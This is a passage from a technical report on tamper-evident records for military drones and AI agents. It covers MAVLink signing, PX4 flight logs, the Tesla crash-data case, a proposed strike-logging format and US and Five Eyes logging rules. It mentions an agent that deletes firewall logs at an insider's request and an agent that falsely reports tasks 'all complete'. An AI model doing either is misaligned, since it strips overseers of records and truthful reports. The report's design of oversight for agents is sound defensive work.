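A physical action needs an independent record too, and that record has to come from something that measured the aircraft or the ground. In the headquarters example, the staff wanted the drone's camera over a particular road. The order has to pass through five steps to achieve that, and each needs its own record:

| Step | Possible record | Where the evidence stops |
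|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The gateway's signed receipt | The command may never have reached the drone |
| Command accepted by the aircraft | The drone's acknowledgement | The drone may not have changed course |
| Controls moved | Motor commands and motion readings in the flight log | The drone may not have reached the new orbit |
| Position reported | Messages from the navigation system | The reported position may be false |
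| Area observed | Pictures labelled with time and place | They may show cloud, or a different road |

The last two records often come from the same source, because a drone usually labels its pictures with the position from its own navigation system. To check that position, an analyst would have to recognise the road in the picture, for instance by comparing it with an older picture of the same place.

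### What the drone acknowledges

MAVLink is a common protocol for messages between drones and their ground stations. Its *Command Protocol* describes how a ground station sends a command with up to seven parameters, which can include a latitude, longitude and altitude. The drone replies with an acknowledgement that contains a result code. If no acknowledgement arrives, the ground station resends the command and gives up after a set number of attempts.

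The code "accepted" means that the command is valid and the drone will attempt it. For most commands, the drone sends nothing further about the command. The developers of PX4, an open-source autopilot that uses MAVLink, describe the same code as "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". A programmer who relied on that description could program the headquarters' gateway to record a move as completed when the drone had only accepted the command.

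For commands that take longer, the drone can report its progress as a percentage before it sends a final result. If the command succeeds, the final code is also "accepted". The code therefore means that the drone will try when it is the only reply, but that the drone has finished when it follows progress reports. These two cases look the same in a receipt that copies only the latest code, so the gateway should keep the whole sequence.

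Corrections can also go wrong. Suppose the agent sends the wrong coordinates in a long-running command, notices the mistake, and sends the same command with the right ones. The drone should return "temporarily rejected", because the ground station has to cancel the first command before it can restart it. If the agent ignores that reply, the drone will finish the wrong move and return a genuine success code for it.

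Even the coordinates in a command can be ambiguous. MAVLink has two message formats for commands, and only one includes the frame of reference, such as whether an altitude is above sea level or above the take-off point. The other leaves this to the drone's software, so an auditor who found "500 metres" in such a command would also need to know which software the drone was running.

### What MAVLink signing protects

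MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* sets out an optional way to check where messages come from. The ground station and the drone share a 32-byte secret key *K*, and the sender adds a tag to each message:

*t* = the first 48 bits of H(*K* | message | link number | time)

A MAVLink "signature" is a message authentication code, a tag computed with a key that both ends share. It stops an outsider from giving the drone orders. Someone guessing tags at random, a thousand times a second, would need about 9,000 years on average to get one right. But because either end could have produced the tag, it could not settle a dispute with a contractor who flew the drone and denied receiving an order.

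The timestamp in the tag is meant to stop recorded messages from being sent again, and it is poor evidence of when an event happened. A drone without its own clock may take the time from satellite navigation, and a device that receives a correctly signed message with a later time moves its own time forward to match. According to MAVLink's documentation, the result may differ significantly from the real time.

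Investigators may never see the tags, because MAVLink advises operators to remove them before saving messages in a telemetry log. This is meant to stop attackers from collecting material for working out the key. The tags protect orders on their way to the drone, but an investigator who later opens a log without them has nothing to verify. The headquarters could fix this by signing each finished log file with a separate key.

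In PX4, signing is off by default. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, classifies the resulting weakness as missing authentication for a critical function. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, an operator must change a setting and install a key over USB to turn signing on. Even then, the drone accepts three kinds of unsigned message, including warnings about nearby aircraft, because the devices that send them may not support signing. A false warning could therefore enter the drone's record even with signing on.

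PX4 stores the key on the drone's memory card, where anyone holding the card can read it. An enemy who recovered the card from a wreck could use the key to forge reports from the drone or orders from the ground station. If other drones used the same key, the enemy could forge their messages too.

### What the flight log holds

The flight log is more informative than the acknowledgements. PX4's *ULog File Format* lists sensor readings, the drone's estimates of its own motion, the software version and the settings in use. An investigator can compare these with one another. If the drone turned towards the new orbit, the motion sensors and the navigation data should show the turn at the same moment.

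The log format has no signature or hash, so anyone with the memory card could edit or replace the log. A convincing forger would have to change many related readings consistently, which is harder than changing "rejected" to "accepted", but nothing in the file would prove that the log was genuine. PX4 can encrypt its logs, though this is off by default, according to PX4's *Log Encryption*. Encryption keeps the contents secret but does not identify the writer. PX4 protects each log's key with a public key, so anyone who has that public key could encrypt a false log.

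Logs also have gaps. PX4's developers found that most of the memory cards they tested paused several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds each time. If the drone runs out of space to hold the waiting data, it loses some and records how long the gap lasted. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 9 metres in 300 milliseconds, so such a gap hardly matters for establishing which orbit it flew, but could matter a great deal at the moment of a collision or a weapon release. A log may also stop in the middle of an entry. A program that reads the log then discards the unfinished entry, which in a crash could be the last thing the drone recorded.

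### False positions, jammed links and lost aircraft

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An enemy can transmit false signals with the timing that belongs to another place. If *p* is the drone's true position and *e* is the error that the false signals cause, the drone sends:

*p* + *e*, Sign(*sk*, *p* + *e*)

The signature is valid even though the position is wrong by *e*. The drone's motion sensors could expose a sudden jump of a kilometre, because no drone can move that fast. A slow shift is harder to detect, because small motion sensors build up errors of their own over time. At one metre per second, the false position would be 1.2 kilometres from the true one after 20 minutes. A radar track from the ground would be better evidence, because it does not depend on the drone's receiver.

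Jamming causes a different gap because noise on the radio link stops reports from reaching headquarters, although the drone may be exactly where it should be. The onboard log continues, but staff can read it only when the link returns or the drone lands. Meanwhile, the agent might report the last known position as the current one. At 30 metres per second, a five-minute-old position could be wrong by 9 kilometres, so status reports should give the age of every position.

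MAVLink's rules also complicate delayed reports, because a receiver should discard any signed message whose timestamp is more than a minute behind its own time. If a drone stored its reports during the jamming and sent them afterwards, it would have to sign them again. The new tags would carry the time of sending, so the drone would need to include the original times in the reports themselves.

If the drone is destroyed, its log is usually destroyed too, and headquarters has only the messages that arrived before the link failed. This is a particular problem with attack drones that explode on their targets. A hit and a shoot-down can both leave a series of positions that stops, with nothing in the record to distinguish them.

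An aircraft that drops a weapon may survive to report the release, but its report shows only that the release mechanism operated. The weapon may then fail, miss, or hit the intended building when the people inside are not the ones the commander expected. Determining what happened requires another observation, usually a later picture from a second aircraft or a satellite. Smoke or cloud can obscure the picture, and visible damage to a roof does not show who was inside the building.

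### Signing keys inside sensors

A secure element is a chip that generates a private key, keeps it inside and signs data on request. If a drone signed its position log with such a chip, neither its headquarters nor an enemy who captured the memory card would have the key needed to forge the log.

The chip cannot judge what it signs, so its place in the system matters:

| Where the key is | What can still produce a valid signature on false data |
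|---|---|
| In the ground station | Tampering or faults on the drone or the radio link, as well as everything below |
| In the autopilot | Altered or faulty autopilot software, as well as everything below |
| In the navigation receiver | False satellite signals |
| In the camera | A photograph held in front of the lens, or a view of the wrong road |

Storing the signing key inside the sensor leaves the fewest people and programs able to change a reading before it is signed. The chip could also number its records with a counter that only goes up, so a gap in the numbers would show that someone had removed an entry from the middle of the log. Neither measure helps when the sensor receives a false signal.

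Somebody would have to keep a list of which key belongs to which sensor and update it whenever a crew replaced a camera. An enemy who captured a drone could not easily copy its keys but could still get the chip to sign false data. Headquarters would therefore need to revoke the keys of every drone it lost.

### Benavides v. Tesla and the maker's copy

A record can also be genuine but inaccessible. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides Leon family sued Tesla and sought a file that the car had recorded about the crash.

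Such a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, contains what the car's cameras and other systems detected. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, use court records to reconstruct what happened to this one. The car uploaded it to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, and the servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. After that, Tesla, which the victims would later sue, had the only copy that anyone could easily read.

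A Florida police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months later. A technician there copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. When the plaintiffs requested the crash data in 2023, Tesla searched its indexes for the car's computer and for the trip. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found no match and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. The snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database, though any such deletion was incomplete.

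The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, refused because starting the computer could trigger a software update and overwrite the file. The hacker worked from an exact copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found the snapshot data and an automatic receipt confirming that Tesla had received it. The receipt had been on the car for more than five years, and it disproved Tesla's account.

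Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs for retrieving the data.

The two sides still disputed who was to blame after the data were recovered. A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at a steady 62 miles per hour. Tesla argued that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and according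 to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court in July to overturn the judgment.

Signatures would have made little difference to this dispute, which was mainly about access to the data. The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the car's computers, over which Tesla had no control. If a contractor stores a drone's flight data, the headquarters would be in the plaintiffs' position after an accident. The contract should require the drone to send the headquarters a copy of the data before deleting its own. Staff who recover a crashed drone should copy its memory before switching it on.

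Stronger protection can make data harder for independent investigators to recover. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened access to its cars' data and that the same extraction would no longer be possible. A military buyer that asks for locked recorders should therefore make sure someone other than the manufacturer can open them.

### The Defense AI Profile

*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes using signed records for air strikes. Its format, the Defense AI Profile (DAP), is designed to log every step from an AI system identifying a target to the weapon's release and the damage assessment. Kamimura adapted DAP from an audit format for financial trading, changing "order placed" to "strike recommended" and "executed" to "weapons released".

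The entries form a hash chain, and software signs each one. DAP's central rule is that every strike recommendation must have exactly one recorded human response:

∀ recommendation, ∃! response ∈ {authorise, reject, modify, abort, halt, escalate}

The symbol ∃! means "there is exactly one". Kamimura's sample code shows how little such a record may prove about the review itself.

| Item in the record | How the sample code fills it in |
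|---|---|
| The commander reviewed the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians | "True", unless another program specifies otherwise |
| The commander reviewed the legal assessment | "True", unless another program specifies otherwise |
| The strike complies with the rules of engagement | Always "True" |
| Length of the review | The difference between two times that another program supplies |
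| Signature | A shared-key tag labelled as an Ed25519 signature, made with the same key for the AI's entries and the commander's |

If a programmer forgot to connect the first item to the commander's screen, every authorisation would state that the commander had reviewed the estimate, and every tag would be valid. Kamimura says the shared-key tag is a stand-in that users should replace with real signatures. Real signatures would not correct the default values, and they could show who had approved the strike only if each commander had a separate key.

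Kamimura treats the length of the review as evidence, because a very short one suggests that the commander merely approved what the AI proposed. But the demonstration simulates a 70-second review by adding 70 seconds to a timestamp. The program doesn't wait, so in the log the commander's decision comes about 70 seconds before the end of the review that led to it. The sample checks still report the log as valid.

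The completeness check also has problems. If a commander authorised a strike and then called it off, the log would contain two responses, and the check would report an error even though the record was accurate. The check does not compare weapon releases with authorisations, so a log showing a weapon released without approval would pass. It would also fail to detect a recommendation that the AI system sent by another route.

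Kamimura proposes giving outsiders such as the International Committee of the Red Cross an unclassified "completeness proof" during a war. In the sample code, the proof consists of a root hash and summary statistics, such as the number of recommendations and the average review time. The recipient could use the root hash to detect later changes to the log, but could not check the statistics without seeing the log entries.

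DAP is at version 0.1, which Kamimura calls a "Conceptual Draft". The sample code can create six of the 18 entry types, but not those for weapon release or damage assessment. Kamimura names no armed force that uses DAP, and none appears to have adopted it.

### The Minab school strike

Kamimura's demonstration uses a real attack as its setting. The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). In the first 24 hours of the war, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

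The Pentagon had not released its findings on the school strike by 26 November, and the cause is not officially established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

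If outdated intelligence was the cause, every record of the strike's execution could be correct. A log could show that an officer approved a set of coordinates, that an aircraft released a weapon at the recorded time and that the weapon hit those coordinates. The staff would have been wrong about the building before the first entry in the log. A hash of an old satellite picture could prove that the staff had used that picture, but not that the building was still used for the same purpose.

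Good records could still help an investigation. They could show the date of the picture, whether a warning reached the targeting staff and who opened it, and which parts of the recommendation came from an AI model. With that last record, investigators might be able to answer the question that Amodei could not. Kamimura writes that nobody can verify cryptographically whether a person reviewed each target in the campaign, but gives no evidence about how Maven keeps its logs.

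In Kamimura's invented version, the AI system reports a school 120.5 metres from the target, and a colonel rejects the strike because of it. This outcome depends on the school already being in the system's data. If the data had still listed the building as military, the damage estimate would not have mentioned a school, and the colonel could have reviewed it carefully and approved the strike. DAP's checks would still have passed.

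## Government logging rules and the burden on operators

Someone has to store, protect and read the records described in earlier sections. The US government learned how expensive this can be when it told its civilian agencies to log far more of their network activity.

### The 2021 memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set federal logging rules in memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021). It issued the memorandum after hackers had entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

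Agencies had to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff could search them quickly, and for 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. They had to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. The required logs included those from Amazon's CloudTrail. Agencies also had to send entries to a central system in near real time, restrict access to the log files and regularly check the files against stored hashes.

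The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies at the final deadline. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) gives these results:

| Tier | Logs that meet the requirements | Deadline | Agencies at this tier in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Not all of the most important | None | 17 |
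| 1, basic | The most important | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Those of high and medium importance | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All | August 2023 | 3 |

The tiers don't show all progress because a single failing system could keep a whole agency in a lower tier. One agency had completed 98% of the requirements for tier 1 and still counted as tier 0.

Seventeen agencies cited a lack of money or other resources, and 17 needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with older systems or gaps in their technology, and eight were short of staff. One agency collected about 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70 a day to comply, or about 25,600 terabytes a year. Another agency expected to have to triple the team that managed and analysed the data.

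Two of the three successful agencies, the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, credited work they had begun before the memorandum. This suggests that two years was too short for agencies that started further behind. One of those agencies estimated it would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors.

### The 2026 replacement

OMB withdrew the memorandum on 22 May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) wrote that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies also needed new AI tools to make sense of what they collected.

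Under the new memorandum, M-26-14, agencies are to set priorities according to risk and must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. But the memorandum's scoring table rates systems with only three months of searchable logs as "Advanced", so an agency could apparently reach the required level without meeting the six-month minimum.

The Advanced level also allows gaps in coverage. An agency must inventory at least 90% of a system's equipment and software and collect logs from at least 90% of what it inventories. It could meet both requirements while logging only 81% of the system, and an agent's actions through the other 19% would go unrecorded.

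The deadlines run from the date the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, reported its release in August, so agencies have until about the summer of 2027 to reach the Advanced level. No results comparable to GAO's exist yet.

According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA's guide treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. CISA was writing about AI that helps analyse logs, but the rule would also suit the headquarters agent. Staff could keep the agent's "all complete" statement as its own account and link it to the receipts.

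Neither memorandum covers national security systems, which normally include systems for commanding forces, so they don't bind a military headquarters. They are still evidence of the burden logging places on a large organisation.

### What governments ask of agents

In a February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask about tamper-proof logs of agents' intent as well as their actions. A record of intent has to come from the agent, so it would still be the agent's own account. They also ask how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The headquarters could do this by storing the officer's signed order before the agent starts.

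NIST took comments until 2 April and planned to produce a practical guide. It wanted to start with agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The project would therefore not initially cover a dishonest contractor's agent, the case Sello was designed for.

Cybersecurity agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave more specific advice in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that an agent's long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs, and that tools may act outside the system that monitors the agent. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

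The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. A similar setup would expose the false "all complete" report.

However, the guidance asks for signatures on commands, not on logs. It also recommends mutual TLS, in which two programs prove their identities when they connect, "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS can't ensure this. Once the connection is open, both programs protect their messages with shared keys, so either could forge a transcript afterwards, as with a MAC.

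The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A headquarters that followed this advice would not let an agent close airspace or move a drone.

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026), a draft US Senate bill, would require a senior official to approve the record-keeping of any "high-consequence" military AI system before the Pentagon used it in operations. The official would have to confirm in writing that the system had logging, auditability and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The published draft leaves the bill number and committee blank, and it would bind the Pentagon only if Congress passed it.

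The bill automatically covers some uses of AI, such as supporting lethal targeting, but does not name agents that send airspace restrictions. The Secretary of Defense could add such agents, since a missed restriction might cause a fatal collision. The bill would also require developers of the most capable models to report newly discovered deceptive behaviour within seven days if it posed a significant risk. The Pentagon would need its own execution logs to check whether a company had reported every case.

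The texts differ on who may write the record:

| Text | Force | Must the agent be unable to write the record? | Must the operator be unable to change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 | Withdrawn | Not addressed | No; staff whose jobs require it may modify log files |
| M-26-14 | In force, with exceptions for national security and some Pentagon systems | Not addressed | No; it asks for regular hashing at the Advanced level |
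| NIST concept paper | None; it asks questions | No; the agent logs its own actions | It asks for tamper-proof logs but doesn't specify against whom |
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Yes | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | None unless enacted | Not specified | Not specified |

None of them clearly requires a record that the operator cannot change. A headquarters could satisfy the bill's wording with a log its own administrators can rewrite, unless the approving official demanded more.

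### A burden estimate for a headquarters

The following estimate is for a fairly large headquarters. Its values are assumptions, except for the size of a receipt, which some evidence supports. One agency told GAO that it logged more than 13 billion events a day in almost 15 terabytes, or about 1.15 kilobytes each. A Sello receipt is 467 bytes.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 50 |
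| Tool calls per agent per day | 400 |
| Receipts per call | 2 (decision and outcome) |
| Size of each receipt | 1.2 kB |
| Stored inputs and outputs per call | 20 kB |
| Calls that a program flags because the report and the record disagree | 1% |
| Time for a person to review a flagged call | 5 minutes |

The agents make 50 × 400 = 20,000 calls a day. The daily burden is then:

storage = 20,000 × (2 × 1.2 kB + 20 kB) = 448 MB

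review = 20,000 × 0.01 × 5 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or 16.7 hours

A year of records comes to 164 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. The reviews would take about three people working 40 hours a week.

The two burdens can be compared in money. Suppose the headquarters keeps three copies for a year and pays $100 per gigabyte, a deliberately high price to allow for classified storage. Storage then costs about $49,000 a year. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60, the cost of review depends on the share of calls flagged:

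| Share flagged | Reviews per day | Hours per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.7 | $36,500 |
| 1% | 200 | 16.7 | $365,000 |
| 4% | 800 | 66.7 | $1,460,000 |

Human attention costs more than storage unless the program flags very few calls and storage is very expensive. A 4% flag rate is plausible, since NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of correct replies in its benchmark, though that rate was per reply, not per call. The five-minute estimate may be too low. When the Defense Message System failed to deliver messages, one command had to telephone every location.

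Storage can become the larger problem if the headquarters logs carelessly. The runtime sends the whole conversation back to the model after each call, so a log that saves every one of these transmissions stores the early text again and again. If each call adds 20 kB, a conversation of 40 calls takes up

20 kB × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 16.4 MB

The new text alone would take 0.8 megabytes. Across all 50 agents, careless logging would add 8.2 gigabytes a day instead of 0.4. A single drone camera sending video at 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day.

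The civilian agencies struggled with storage because they were logging whole networks. The headquarters' 40,000 receipts a day are far fewer than 13 billion events. But if the headquarters also kept network and operating-system logs to detect an agent that bypassed the gateway, it could face the same storage problem that kept agencies from meeting the 2021 memorandum's requirements.

### Checking only consequential actions

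Any delay to operations would come mainly from people, because creating a signature takes less than a millisecond. Suppose 5% of the calls, or 1,000 a day, change something outside the headquarters, such as a unit's orders or a drone's course. If an officer had to spend a minute approving each one, approvals would take 16.7 hours a day. Orders would wait in a queue, and an airspace restriction might be issued too late to keep an aircraft out.

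The reply is that people need to check only the actions that matter. OMB moved in this direction in 2026, and both the Five Eyes guidance and Gillibrand's bill reserve their strictest controls for high-impact uses. In the example, the headquarters could require prior approval only for the few calls that are dangerous or hard to reverse. For the rest of the 1,000, a person would review any mismatch afterwards. If 1% of calls produced a mismatch, that would be about ten reviews a day.

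The other 19,000 calls would produce about 190 mismatches, and staff could review a random 20 of them. That would bring the total to 30 reviews, or 2.5 hours a day instead of 16.7. If one faulty tool caused 19 of the 190 mismatches, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one day in nine, so staff would probably notice the fault within a day or two. But the sample would usually miss a single serious error among the 190.

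This approach depends on sorting the calls correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Even then, a call that looks harmless can have serious results. Looking up a unit's position changes nothing, but if the lookup returns an old position, the agent may close the wrong block of airspace.

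The headquarters should therefore limit the reviews, not the receipts. Recording the lookups adds little burden, and an investigator may need them later to explain a wrong order.

### Keys for deployed units

Signing receipts in the field requires keeping keys there. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but do not propose an answer. The Five Eyes guidance recommends short-lived credentials and a central service that approves every request. A ship under radio silence cannot reach a central service, so it would need its own gateway and a copy of the rules, which might go out of date.

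It would also need certificates that last through the silence. Longer lifetimes help an enemy who captures a key, because other units that are out of contact will not hear that headquarters has revoked it. For a force with 200 signing devices:

| Certificate lifetime | Renewals per day | Longest time a captured key could fool a unit out of contact | Lasts through five days of silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
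| 1 day | 200 | 1 day | No |
| 7 days | 29 | 7 days | Yes, if renewed no more than two days before |
| 30 days | 7 | 30 days | Yes, if renewed no more than 25 days before |

Using a separate signing key for each day would limit the damage to past records if the device were captured. Before the ship sails, its signing device generates 30 key pairs, and headquarters certifies each public key for one date. The device deletes each private key when its day ends. An enemy who captures the device on day 12 gets the keys for days 12 to 30, so headquarters must revoke them. But neither the enemy nor the ship's own crew can forge new entries for days 1 to 11, provided the device has deleted those keys. This property, called forward security, would also make it harder to rewrite a log that no outside witness has seen for several days.

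The device needs a reliable clock to know when to change keys. Young told agencies to set their log clocks by GPS where possible, but an enemy can jam or imitate GPS signals. A clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or 8.6 seconds in five days. That drift hardly matters for a key that changes daily, but it could make two events that different units recorded appear in the wrong order.

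Sending the records home can take longer than making them. Suppose one agent on the ship makes 400 calls a day, with two 1.2 kB receipts per call. Five days of receipts come to 4.8 megabytes. Sending them over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second would take almost four and a half hours, and an enemy could use the transmission to locate the ship. The latest hash and its signature total about 96 bytes and would take a third of a second. The ship could send those first, so that any later change to the log could be detected, and deliver the receipts in port.

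### Classified and captured logs

A log may need a higher classification than most of its entries. For example, a month of airspace restrictions could show where a force usually flies before an attack, even if each restriction may reveal little by itself. Booth and colleagues raise a related question about agents, which may combine data that are more sensitive together than apart.

Classification also limits who can review the log. In the related field of cyber threat intelligence sharing, 14 of 24 agencies told GAO that classification caused difficulties, and at least two had too few cleared staff. The headquarters in the estimate would need three reviewers cleared for everything its agents handle. It could reduce the problem by keeping receipts without message contents at a lower classification, so more people could check for missing or failed calls. Only people reviewing particular orders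 would then need access to the contents.

An enemy who captured a unit's log could learn who gives orders to whom, how quickly the unit responds and which of its systems often fail. Records of refused calls would be especially useful because they show what the gateway's rules forbid. The unit could encrypt each entry with the headquarters' public key, as Sello does, so that the device could write entries but not read them back. It could also delete old entries once headquarters confirmed that it had at least two copies. An enemy could still see the times and sizes of the entries left on the device unless the unit hid those too.

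A digital signature that lets an inspector prove a headquarters issued an order would also let an enemy with a readable copy of the log prove it publicly. The headquarters could not plausibly call the document a forgery. A message authentication code (MAC) would avoid this risk, but it would also leave the inspector without proof.
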